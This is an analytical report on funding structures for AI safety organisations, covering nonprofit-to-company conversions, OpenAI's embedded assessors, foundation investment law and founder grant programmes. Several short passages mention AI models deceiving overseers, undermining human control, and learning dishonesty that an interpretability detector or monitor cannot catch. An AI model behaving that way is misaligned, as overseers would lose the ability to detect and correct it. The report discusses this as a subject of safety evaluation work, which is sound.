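Smaller organisations have also moved from donations to investors. Elicit makes software that finds scientific papers and extracts information from them. It began inside Ought, a nonprofit that wanted machine learning to help people reason well. In September 2023 Ought sold the intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation and transferred most of its staff there. Three independent directors with no conflicting interest in the company made the decision, with help from nonprofit lawyers and an outside valuation. Ought (2023) said the main reason was scale, since the company could raise money to expand.

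Elicit raised $9 million from a group led by the venture firm Fifty Years, and said at the time that more than 200,000 researchers used its product each month. The jobs site Simplify lists $31 million raised over two rounds by August 2026, and says staff grew by about 5 per cent in a year. On those figures, Elicit has survived and raised another $22 million, but its staff hasn't grown quickly. It may have grown in other ways, since a software company can add users without adding many staff.

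Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive the people who use or oversee them. It started in 2023 with donations received through a fiscal sponsor, the charity Rethink Priorities. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would find it hard to meet it at scale. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape.

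Fifty Years led this investment too. Apollo did not announce a total for the round, but said investors had offered more than it wanted to take. Juniper Ventures and Macroscopic were among them. Donors still pay for part of Apollo's research and its policy work.

Apollo reserved some of its board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote AI 2027. When Apollo announced this, the board had three seats, one of them for a mission director. A board of six would have two. In both cases mission directors would hold a third of the votes, so they couldn't block a decision that everyone else supported.

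Ought, a donor-funded charity, kept shares in Elicit, so it gains if Elicit does well. Apollo's company bought the research it needed from Apollo's donor-funded nonprofit at a price set by a valuation firm. If each charity had handed over work worth $2 million and each company later became 50 times as valuable, the charity with shares could have up to $100 million, before allowing for shares sold to later investors, while the charity that took cash would still have $2 million.

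Ought made its decision in the year after FTX collapsed, when money for AI safety was scarce. But Apollo made its decision when Coefficient Giving was rapidly increasing its grants, so a shortage of donations can't fully explain such moves. Apollo wanted to sell a product, and it expected investors to pay for that more readily than donors would.

Luthien, a small project that builds safeguards for AI coding agents, gave up its nonprofit form in 2026, partly because grants moved more slowly than its market. It was also still waiting for the American tax authorities to approve its charity status, and it had joined Seldon Lab, a startup programme that accepts only for-profit companies. Founders who join such a programme for its advice or contacts also have to be for-profit.

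### Goodfire

Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools, never depended on donations. It was already a public benefit corporation when it raised a $7 million seed round in August 2024. Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round in April 2025, and Anthropic took part, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026, B Capital led a $150 million round at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors in the February round got 12 per cent of the company.

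Their stake may already be worth several times what they paid. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, as The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026. At $5 billion, a 12 per cent stake would be worth $600 million. According to Mowshowitz's account of the report, Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

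The refusal is some evidence that venture investors won't force a safety company to sell to the first large developer that asks. It isn't strong evidence, because investors who have seen a company's value quadruple in nine months may expect a higher price later.

Goodfire's work has also moved closer to making models. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, its announcement of the February round, describes a growing effort to use interpretability in training. In one project, Goodfire detected signs of invented answers inside a language model and used them to train the model, which halved how often it made things up.

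According to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*, this sparked a debate among safety researchers over whether interpretability could remain an independent check. Suppose a tool detects dishonesty from a certain pattern inside a model, and developers then train the model not to produce that pattern. The model might become more honest, or it might learn to be dishonest in a way the tool can't detect, in which case the training would have ruined the tool developers needed to find the problem. Goodfire answers that developers already train models without knowing what the training changes, and that its methods give them more precise control.

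Training was already part of the plan in April 2025, when the announcement of the funding round included a promise of new ways to "train, and align AI models". Critics took it for a change of direction almost a year later. Training also fits the pattern of a company following its market, because customers have a commercial reason to want better-trained models.

### METR

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became independent in 2023. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and METR has since sought a wider range of donors, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. METR told Transformer that its ban on money from AI companies also covers their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it had been stricter than that in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

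METR secured $71 million in commitments under these rules, more than Goodfire raised in its April 2025 round and nearly half of what Goodfire raised in February 2026. At least one donor-funded evaluator can now raise money on the scale of a successful startup.

Donors don't get a share of METR and can't sell it to an AI developer, but METR still has to negotiate with the companies it studies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could reveal.

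Not every donor-funded group has done as well as METR. Redwood Research is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how to use AI safely even if it is untrustworthy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found in Redwood's tax filings that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to only $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Accounting may explain part of the fall, because American charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the donor promises it. Even so, an organisation with a few large donors may have to live on its reserves between grants.

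### Evidence of mission drift

An organisation undergoes *mission drift* when its goals gradually shift towards whatever its sources of money reward. Carol N and Chen think every organisation tends to drift this way, whether it depends on customers or donors. Showing that an organisation has drifted requires evidence both that its goals changed and that its sources of money rewarded the change.

OpenAI is the clearest case. Its donors in 2015 funded a laboratory with no shareholders. It loosened its structure in 2019 to bring in investors, then replaced that structure in 2025, while SoftBank's money depended on a change. Both changes gave investors more of what they wanted. OpenAI could reply that its mission was always to make advanced AI benefit everyone, and that it couldn't do so without enough computing power to build it.

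The evidence on Apollo is more reassuring but covers less than a year. Selling shares hasn't stopped it from doing the work that donors used to support. Apollo tested OpenAI's models o1 and o3 for deception before the change, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 for strategic deception and sabotage, published in July 2026.

The risk lies in Apollo's new product, Watcher. According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo sells this software to security and engineering managers to monitor coding agents and enforce a company's rules on them. One way a company like his could go astray, Hobbhahn wrote in *The case for AGI safety products*, is by finding that AI developers are too small a market and starting to make products for ordinary businesses without a clear reason to think the work would help with more dangerous systems.

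Apollo has entered that wider market on purpose, so serving it isn't itself a sign of drift. A donor could check for drift by asking how well Watcher performs against models trained to deceive it, and whether that improves each year.

An organisation's work can also change for reasons unrelated to its funding. METR, which has always been funded by donors, used to be known for testing individual models. Its 2026 risk report assesses whole companies, including how they monitor the AI they use internally. METR made this change because a model can now cause harm inside a company long before its release. If METR had taken venture money in 2025, critics might have blamed its investors for the change.

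Drift can also take years to appear. OpenAI took its first investors more than three years after it began, and its most serious conflict over control came four years after that. Someone looking for drift there in late 2019 might have found little. Apollo and Goodfire are still so young that the absence of an obvious betrayal is only weak evidence against drift.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4 and has never limited itself to one kind of organisation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records that it brought in METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs to test its o3 model in 2025. Pattern Labs was a company, while donors supported the other two.

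On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that makes the testing tool Docent. The agreements allow an unusually direct comparison because one AI developer is dealing with two nonprofits and two investor-backed companies at the same time.

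| Assessor | Source of money | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Investors and donors | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | Investors | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Donors | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
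| Transluce | Donors | OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation | Six weeks, and no results published on internal-only models |

The assessors' subjects largely overlap, and their work doesn't divide neatly by source of money. Apollo, a company, is doing work much like METR's, and both are looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own checks may have missed. Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, although it will also publish some of them. To Mowshowitz, this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire has the most venture money of the four and the least public role, but the reason may be that its tools are especially useful for finding faults during training, rather than its funding.

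Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI provides its computing, equipment and desks. Refusing payment hasn't led to better terms. Transluce's stay is much shorter than Apollo's, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can ask it to remove confidential material from its report. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes two safeguards: the full version of the findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will publish a record of the access it asked for and didn't get.

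Apollo negotiated similar protection. OpenAI may ask it to leave out confidential information, but may not ask it to leave out a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement.

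All of this falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside testers need the same access as employees for their testing to be meaningful. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

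The developer's control over access thus limits both nonprofits and companies. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also set out principles in September for how outside assessors should work, including time for the company to fix problems before anyone published them. Several well-funded evaluators could refuse to take part until such rules improved, but one that needs OpenAI's business would find it harder to refuse.

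The organisations also differ in whether AI companies can own shares in them. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, holds shares in Goodfire, and OpenAI has considered buying Goodfire, which is now examining OpenAI's models. Goodfire's investors could gain a great deal if those talks resumed, so Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can buy shares in METR or Transluce.

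Transluce starts its six weeks in early December 2026, and Apollo's team has four months. Their reports in 2027 will show how much each could publish and how openly it criticised OpenAI. Each assessor is studying something different, so even a much harsher report from one of the nonprofits might only mean that it was given the part of OpenAI's work with more to criticise.

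## Choosing the form of the money

A funder who has decided to back the engineer still has to choose the form of the money. The funder could give her $1 million, lend it to her, use it to buy shares in her organisation, or promise to pay it once the audits are done. The form determines who loses money if she fails, who can overrule her, and who profits if the organisation becomes valuable.

| Form | Who bears the loss | Who controls the work | If it succeeds | Where it fits |
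|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to a person | Donor | The person | She can found an organisation of any kind | A few months of trying out an idea |
| Grant through a fiscal sponsor | Donor | The sponsor, in law | The project can become independent | A team that can't wait for charity status |
| Grant to a nonprofit | Donor | The nonprofit's board | Any surplus stays in the charity | Work that nobody will buy |
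| Grant to a PBC | Donor | Directors and shareholders | Shareholders keep the gain | The public part of a commercial project |
| Program-related investment | Foundation | Directors, within agreed conditions | The foundation gets its money back, perhaps with a profit | Charitable work that earns too little for investors |
| Shares bought by a safety-minded fund | The fund's investors | Directors, subject to any vetoes | Founder and fund share the gain | A product with customers |
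| Advance purchase commitment | The company and its backers, until it delivers | The company | The funder pays the agreed price | A result the funder can specify beforehand |
| Prize paid after results | Contestants and their backers | Contestants | The winner gets the money | A result that is easy to recognise but hard to plan |

### Gifts to people and charities

With $60,000, the engineer could leave her job for four months, run a trial audit and find out whether she wants to lead an organisation. But American tax law makes it awkward to give her the money directly. Donors can't deduct gifts to individuals, according to *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*, a guide from the IRS, the American tax authority. A private foundation may also owe tax on a grant to an individual unless it has IRS approval in advance. The IRS manual *Taxable Expenditures of Private Foundations* (1999) says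 the tax was meant partly to discourage such grants. Donors usually avoid the problem by giving to a public charity that makes small grants to individuals.

A fiscal sponsor helps a team that is ready to start but has no charity status. Sponsors commonly keep 5 to 10 per cent of a grant, so the engineer would lose $50,000 to $100,000 of a $1 million grant. The sponsor can also refuse to pay for something she wants. She should settle at the start who will own the test data, the software and the name if she later leaves.

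A grant to an established public charity is legally the simplest option. The donor can deduct it, and a foundation doesn't have to supervise the spending closely. A new nonprofit with a single rich backer has to be more careful, because many charities qualify as public by having broad support. If it gets nearly all its money from one source for years, it may become a private foundation, and other foundations would then have to supervise any grants they made to it.

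### Giving money to a company

A commenter under Carol N and Chen's article asked whether donors could give a founder seed money and let her keep all of her company. They can, but the owners then keep all the profit. If a foundation gives $1 million to the engineer's PBC and she sells it for $50 million, the foundation gets nothing back.

An American foundation therefore has to tie the money to a charitable purpose, and any benefit to private owners must be incidental to that purpose. A grant to publish a free set of safety tests would be much easier to defend than a grant to hire a sales team. The foundation must also exercise "expenditure responsibility", a form of extra oversight that applies to grants to companies and to some nonprofits. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* sets out what the foundation must do:

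1. Before the grant, look into the organisation's history and managers.
2. Get a signed promise to repay any money that isn't used for the grant's purpose, keep records the foundation can inspect, and spend nothing on lobbying or elections.
3. Collect annual reports on the spending and progress, and report the grant to the IRS.

A foundation that fails on any of these owes tax on the grant. One foundation left a grant off its annual return, added it in a late correction, and still owed the tax. The rules are more lenient when the recipient misuses the money, provided that the foundation takes reasonable steps to recover it and suspends further payments. Similar duties have applied to some grants from donor-advised funds since 2006, according to *Expenditure Responsibility* by the law firm Adler & Colvin.

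A careful grantmaker would ask most of these questions anyway. The paperwork still takes up scarce staff time, however.

### Program-related investments

A *program-related investment* is a loan or share purchase that a US private foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose, without profit as a significant aim. A foundation owes a 10 per cent tax on any investment that jeopardises its charitable work, but program-related investments are exempt, according to the IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)*.

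A program-related investment may turn out to be very profitable without losing its status, as long as profit wasn't a significant reason for making it. To judge this, the IRS considers whether investors who cared only about profit would be likely to accept the same terms. A foundation that joined one of Goodfire's funding rounds on the same terms as the venture firms would struggle to show that profit wasn't a significant reason, though it might still be able to buy the shares as an ordinary investment.

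The Treasury's final rules, published in the Federal Register (2016), include an example that a safety funder could adapt. A foundation invests in a drug company's subsidiary, which is developing a vaccine against a disease that mainly affects poor people in developing countries. The subsidiary agrees to sell the vaccine to those people at a price they can afford and to publish its research promptly. It may charge the market price to anyone who can pay it.

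A foundation could fund the engineer's testing software in the same way. It might buy $1 million of shares if she agreed to publish her methods and let public-interest auditors use the software free, while banks paid the full price. The Treasury regards an exit condition tied to the charitable purpose as an important sign that the purpose is genuine, so the foundation could promise, for example, to sell its shares once sales to banks covered the cost of the free service. The Treasury doesn't treat PBC status as decisive. The foundation would also have to exercise expenditure responsibility, because the IRS counts these investments as grants under those rules.

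The main attraction is that the foundation can use the money again. If half of it comes back on average each time, $1 million eventually pays for

$1 million ÷ (1 − 0.5) = $2 million of work

When money is plentiful, getting some of it back is worth less, but lawyers and grantmakers take just as long to arrange the repayment. A plain grant may then be better, even for a project that could repay some of the money.

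### How much of the company a founder keeps

A safety-minded fund buys shares on much the same terms as any other investor, and each later round shrinks its stake along with the founder's. A founder who sells 20 per cent of the company in each of three rounds keeps

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2 per cent

| After | Founder | First investor | Second investor | Third investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 80% | 20% | | |
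| Round 2 | 64% | 16% | 20% | |
| Round 3 | 51.2% | 12.8% | 16% | 20% |

The table leaves out shares for staff. If each round also set aside 5 per cent for them, the founder would keep only 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 42 per cent.

Even a founder with 51 per cent of the shares may not control the company. Weiss explains that, besides taking board seats, investors often hold vetoes over important decisions long before they own a majority. If the founders have two seats and three investors have one each, the investors can outvote the founders.

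A founder with 51 per cent of the company may also receive less than 51 per cent of the sale price. Startup investors usually have a "liquidation preference", which lets them take back what they paid before the founders and staff receive anything. Suppose the three investors paid $2 million, $8 million and $30 million. If the company is then sold for $40 million, they can take all of it.

A safety-minded fund that invested first would now own 12.8 per cent, which is too little to block a decision by voting. If it wants to stop the company from being sold to a large AI developer, it should negotiate a veto when it invests.

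Investors in such a fund may have to accept lower returns. Barber, Morse and Yasuda, in *Impact Investing* (2021), found that venture funds with a social aim earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than ordinary ones. From investors' choices, they estimated that these investors were willing to give up 2.5 to 3.7 points. Over ten years, $1 million grows to about $2.6 million at 10 per cent a year, and to about $1.7 million at 5.3 per cent.

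*The Risk and Return of Impact Investing Funds* (Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau, 2024) found, by contrast, that impact funds did no worse than comparable private funds after adjusting for exposure to stock-market risk. Neither study was about AI safety, where one early investment in Anthropic could outweigh a whole portfolio of failures.

### Why control rights can fail

Investors in smaller companies also have the leverage that OpenAI's backers had over its directors, according to Gad Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school. Venture investors pay in stages, so a company running out of cash has to take their wishes seriously whatever its charter says.

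Weiss gives an example in which the board cares only about society's interests. Releasing the company's product now would be worth 5 units to society. Adding a safety feature first would make it worth 15, but the investor threatens to withdraw unless the company releases the product at once. If the company closes as a result, society gets nothing. The board therefore releases the product without the feature, and society gets 10 units less than it could have, even though the board had full legal control.

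The example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat. Closing the company would also destroy the investor's stake, so the board might refuse and survive. It could refuse much more safely if a donor had already promised to pay for the extra months of work. In Weiss's example, that promise would save all 10 units without giving the donor any votes. Safety funders could afford to promise this to a company that needed $500,000 to finish a feature, but not to one that needed billions for computing.

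Founders can give a safety funder more power without using an unusual legal form. Weiss points out that ordinary Delaware companies grant investors vetoes through their charters, and that a recent change in the law lets them grant similar rights by contract. A veto over a named decision, such as selling the company or sharing confidential test results, may protect the mission better than a general promise to consider the public interest. Legal rights can also have exceptions. At Anthropic, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

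### Why profit caps can fail

A profit cap limits how much investors can earn, in the hope that they will care less about profit. OpenAI's first investors, for example, could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

Weiss shows how a cap on an owner's payout can make that owner oppose safety work. Two people each own half of a company worth $100 million, and each can veto decisions about safety. One of them can receive at most $50 million. The managers propose a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or to lower it to $90 million, by costing more than it saves.

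| Owner | If the value falls to $90 million | If it rises to $120 million | Average | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $45 million | $60 million | $52.5 million | +$2.5 million |
| Capped at $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | −$2.5 million |

The feature would make the company more valuable on average, but the capped owner can only lose money from it. With a cap of $5 million, the feature would make no financial difference to this owner, and a cap of $500 million would have no effect. The danger is greatest when the cap is close to what the owner already expects to receive.

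Caps also do little to restrain investors who benefit in ways other than financial returns. In 2023, deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7 per cent of the money invested in generative AI startups. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11 per cent put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. A cap would hardly affect an AI developer that bought shares in the engineer's company to learn about her tests.

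Unusual terms also make it harder to raise money. Investors may offer less for shares with a limited return, and staff may ask for higher salaries. Weiss cites a study that found only 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, a period when venture firms made about 50,000 investments. Famous founders can still insist on unusual terms, but investors may turn down an unknown engineer who does the same.

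Weiss's argument is mostly theoretical, and Weiss says OpenAI and Anthropic are too small a sample to judge such structures by. The argument gives funders reason to check who could force a board to give way, but it doesn't show how often boards give way.

### A tax deduction against a chance of growth

A donor who gives to a nonprofit can usually deduct the gift, while a donor who puts money into a company can't. Carol N and Chen weigh this against a company's better chance of becoming large. For a donor in the 37 per cent tax bracket, a $1 gift to charity costs 63 cents after tax relief. The same sacrifice therefore gives a nonprofit

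1 ÷ (1 − 0.37) ≈ 1.59 times as much

or 59 per cent more. But if operating as a company adds a 10 per cent chance of growing tenfold, its expected size is

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.9

or 90 per cent more. On these figures, the company wins.

The tax advantage has since shrunk. From 2026, a donor in the top bracket saves only 35 cents for each dollar deducted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026). The nonprofit therefore gets about 1.54 times as much (1 ÷ 0.65). Donors also get no deduction for gifts up to 0.5 per cent of their income, as Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025) explains. Someone who earns $10 million gets no tax relief on the first $50,000 they give.

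The comparison measures only size, so it leaves out mission drift. Suppose drift makes some share of the company's work useless for safety, while all of the nonprofit's work stays useful.

| Share of the company's work lost to drift | Company's useful size | Nonprofit's useful size | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.90 | 1.54 | Company |
| 10% | 1.71 | 1.54 | Company |
| 19% | 1.54 | 1.54 | Equal |
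| 30% | 1.33 | 1.54 | Nonprofit |

Under the old tax rules, drift of only 16 per cent would have cancelled the company's advantage. Under the new rules, the break-even point rises to 36 per cent if drift occurs only in companies that grow tenfold. This assumption may be more realistic, since a large company has more investors and customers to please.

The result also depends on the 10 per cent chance of growth, which Carol N and Chen offer as an illustration. Without any drift, the company needs an extra chance of growth of about 6 per cent to match the nonprofit. Expected size is also an average of uneven outcomes. In nine cases out of ten, the company doesn't grow and ends up smaller than the nonprofit would have been.

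The tax advantage doesn't apply to many safety funders. The money in a foundation or donor-advised fund has usually earned its donor a deduction already, so $1 buys $1 of work in either organisation. The company then stays ahead until drift reaches 47 per cent, although the foundation will have more paperwork. The 54 per cent figure matters to individuals deciding how to use their own taxable income.

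### Promising to buy a result

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to pay a set price for something that doesn't exist yet. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death in young children. Manufacturers who met the agreed standard would get a higher price for early doses in return for supplying poor countries cheaply afterwards. Suitable vaccines were already far along in development, so the programme is better evidence that a promise can get factories built than that it can lead to an invention.

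A safety funder could make a similar promise for treaty-verification equipment, which governments would probably pay for too late. A promise of $20 million for a device that met a published standard would give investors a reason to pay for the prototype. The funder would need to set the money aside in a way it couldn't easily reverse, because few founders will work three years for a payment the funder might cancel.

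The specification is the funder's main means of control, so mistakes in it are serious. If a funder promised to pay for every audit that ran 500 tests, companies would have a reason to run the 500 cheapest. The method works best when the funder can describe success precisely, which nobody can yet do for most alignment research.

### Prizes and the supply of founders

A prize requires less detail in advance, and a funder can even award one for work it didn't know about beforehand. Supporters often point out how much outside money prizes attract. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spaceflight, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it before one succeeded in 2004.

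That is a good bargain for a donor who is short of money, but it may be a poor one for a field short of founders, because 26 capable teams spent years on the same goal. A prize for treaty verification might occupy five of the few engineers who could have led other missing projects. Entrants also need money to live on while they compete, so a prize alone won't help the engineer leave her job.

Someone else can pay her until then, but will want to be compensated for the risk. Suppose four teams each need $1 million and only one will succeed, three years from now. Investors who back all four and want 20 per cent a year need the winning team to receive

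$4 million × 1.2³ ≈ $6.9 million

The funder could instead have given each of the four teams a $1 million grant. That $4 million would have grown to about $4.6 million over three years at 5 per cent interest, so the prize costs roughly 50 per cent more. In return, the funder pays only for success and doesn't have to choose between the teams at the start. A funder with plenty of money and few grantmakers might reasonably accept the extra cost.

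### Chen's plan: large buyers and many small investors

In the comments under the Manifund article, Chen takes his idea that large funders should pay for proven results and applies it to the whole field. His models include Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that ordered Covid vaccines before they were approved, and Frontier, which promises to buy carbon removal. New organisations would be companies by default, and many separate investors would fund them at each stage, from the first cheque to the largest rounds. Some of these investors could be charities.

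One of his reasons is that founders currently have too little power over funders. A founder who achieves something important must then hope that a grantmaker agrees. If she owned shares, her claim on the reward wouldn't depend on a grantmaker's goodwill.

But Coefficient Giving's staff would still judge each result, so investors would try to predict what the staff would pay for and would favour founders whose work the staff already liked. Although many people would choose which projects to start, founders would still depend on the same grantmakers, who would make their decisions three years later. Several large buyers with different views would reduce this dependence.

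### Should founders get rich?

Chen also thinks companies are much better at recording who deserves credit. They quantify each person's contribution through shares and salaries, whereas charities rely on reputation, which he expects to work badly if the field grows a hundredfold. Successful company founders can also use their money and experience to back the next generation. Chen suggests that Ryan Kidd should have far more money to spend on promising projects that don't fit MATS.

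Ben Stewart of Longview disputes the claim about credit. He argues that a chief executive's pay also reflects influence over the board and a small pool of candidates, and that some senior engineers contribute more value than an executive who earns far more. In his view, company pay replaces a grantmaker's opinion with a board's, and a board has less freedom to put impact first. He also doubts that wealth should bring influence over the field, because he judges people by their reasoning, character and record, but he agrees that past success should give people more say over grants.

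Stewart concedes that companies reward extreme success far better than nonprofits do, and he thinks funders should try to fix this. American tax law allows this within limits, since a charity may pay what similar organisations would ordinarily pay for similar work. A leader of a public charity who receives more than that owes a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and a much larger tax if the excess isn't returned. The charity may also owe a 21 per cent tax on pay above $1 million.

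Reasonable pay can rise with the size of the organisation. Stewart notes that the chief executive of the Gates Foundation earns $1.7 million a year. The founder of a safety charity that spends $100 million a year could therefore earn far more than most nonprofit leaders do now, but still couldn't earn as much as a successful company founder. Someone who kept 51 per cent of a company that sold for $100 million could receive $51 million, which is 30 years' pay at the Gates Foundation rate.

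Whether that gap matters depends on whom the funder wants to attract. A founder who would have given the $51 million away may not miss it. Chen also wants to attract capable people who care less about altruism, and the chance of wealth could decide whether they join. Stewart agrees that the field should use such people, but he worries that they might make the wrong decision when the stakes are high and their incentives conflict with the mission.

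## Finding founders, choosing among them and sizing the grants

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, its public call for founders of AI safety projects, in September 2026, almost certainly on the 9th. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed the call as new one day after listing a related call dated 8 September, and Coefficient Giving last changed the project's home page on the 9th. Tailwind is the clearest case of direct funding, because a founder could in principle go from an idea to $200 million without meeting an investor or a customer.

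### Project Tailwind

Tailwind is looking for "philanthropic founders", a phrase Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* uses to mean people with an entrepreneur's drive who would rather solve a big problem than make a big profit. It wants them to build institutions like those around other dangerous industries, such as incident investigators in aviation and independent auditors in finance. Until recently, AI had nothing similar. Coefficient Giving thinks many people who could build such institutions now work at the leading AI companies and would achieve more by starting their own projects.

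The call comes with a list of wanted projects. According to Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*, each idea has the endorsement of a grantmaker who has thought about the problem and wants to fund a solution. A founder who picks one therefore starts with an advocate inside the funder. Founders can also propose other ideas, and existing teams can apply for projects on the list. Luke Muehlhauser's recruitment posts give examples of what his team has wanted. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* mentions a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and better ways to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* adds work on model specifications, which are developers' documents on how their models should behave.

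Tailwind's talent scouts and referral bounty can find founders a grantmaker would never hear of. But a bounty rewards people for finding founders who can win a grant, which is easier than finding founders who will use it well. A funder could pay half the bounty with the first grant and the other half if the founder earns a second.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant:

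| Stage | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch an organisation and enlarge it |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Not fixed | Back an exceptional founding team, or expand an organisation with a strong record |

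These ranges are wide. A pre-seed grant of $200,000 spread over 18 months comes to about $11,000 a month, enough for one person and a few expenses. A grant of $2 million over nine months comes to about $222,000 a month, which would pay for a small laboratory. The engineer who wants $1 million for five auditors falls in the middle. She could apply before setting up a legal entity, but for a seed grant she would need one, or a fiscal sponsor.

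Founders may pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries. Coefficient Giving asks people who hesitate mainly because of pay to get in touch anyway, because it can usually solve that problem. This removes one of the obstacles that Ryan Kidd blamed for the shortage of founders, though it does not address status.

Candidates send Coefficient Giving a proposal covering their record, abilities and plan, and promising ones then pitch to the team in a brief meeting. Especially strong candidates may go straight to the pitch. Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly after the pitch but doesn't promise a deadline. It won't answer every submission, and it may close the call if too many arrive. It also automatically discards proposals that are unrelated to catastrophic AI risk or that its systems flag as AI-generated. AI-writing detectors make mistakes, so this step could reject a good founder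 before anyone has read her plan.

Companies can apply if they are PBCs and their work has a clear charitable purpose. Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to fund other for-profit companies, and it warns that even a PBC adds time and complexity. With the founder's consent, it will pass a strong commercial proposal to investors who care about safety. That makes sense for a company like the monitoring software company, which investors would probably fund anyway.

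Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published the number of Tailwind applications or a list of the resulting grants. It also didn't say how many grants it expected to make, although for a similar call in global health that opened a day earlier, it expected at least ten pre-seed grants and at least three larger ones (Budiman 2026, *Request for Proposals*). Tailwind's numbers would be unusually useful for telling whether the field was short of grantmakers or founders. It was short of grantmakers if hundreds of capable people applied and Coefficient Giving could investigate only 30 of them, and short of founders if it investigated everyone and found five worth funding.

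### Incubators and smaller programmes

Most other programmes for new founders offer much less money, and some offer more help. Surplus, Austin Chen's incubator, gives founders advice and the company of other founders. The Safe AI Fund offers weekly office hours with Geoff Ralston and introductions to larger investors, according to the listing *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, employs would-be founders while they work out what to build. According to its *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), GovAI aims to give promising applicants a final decision within six weeks of the first conversation.

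| Programme | Money | Share of the company given up |
|---|---|---|
| Tailwind pre-seed grant | $200,000 to $2 million | None |
| GovAI entrepreneur-in-residence | One year's salary and $150,000 from partner funders | None stated |
| Surplus | $100,000 | About 5% |
| Safe AI Fund | $100,000 | About 1% |

A founder who qualifies for Tailwind has little financial reason to choose Surplus. To raise even the amount of Tailwind's smallest grant on Surplus's terms, a founder would give up about 10 per cent of the company. But Tailwind doesn't give founders a group of peers or teach them to design and sell a product, and a first-time founder may need that help more than the extra money. Surplus is also small. About a month after launching it, Chen had interviewed 20 founders and raised $1.5 million, which would fund at most 15 companies and leave nothing for running the programme.

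Halcyon Futures first looks for leaders in business, government and research whom it can help to start something. Seldon Lab accepts only companies, whereas Catalyze Impact let founders choose whether to form one. Eleven organisations took part in Catalyze's pilot programme in London in the winter of 2024–25, and several soon received money from a donor network it had assembled.

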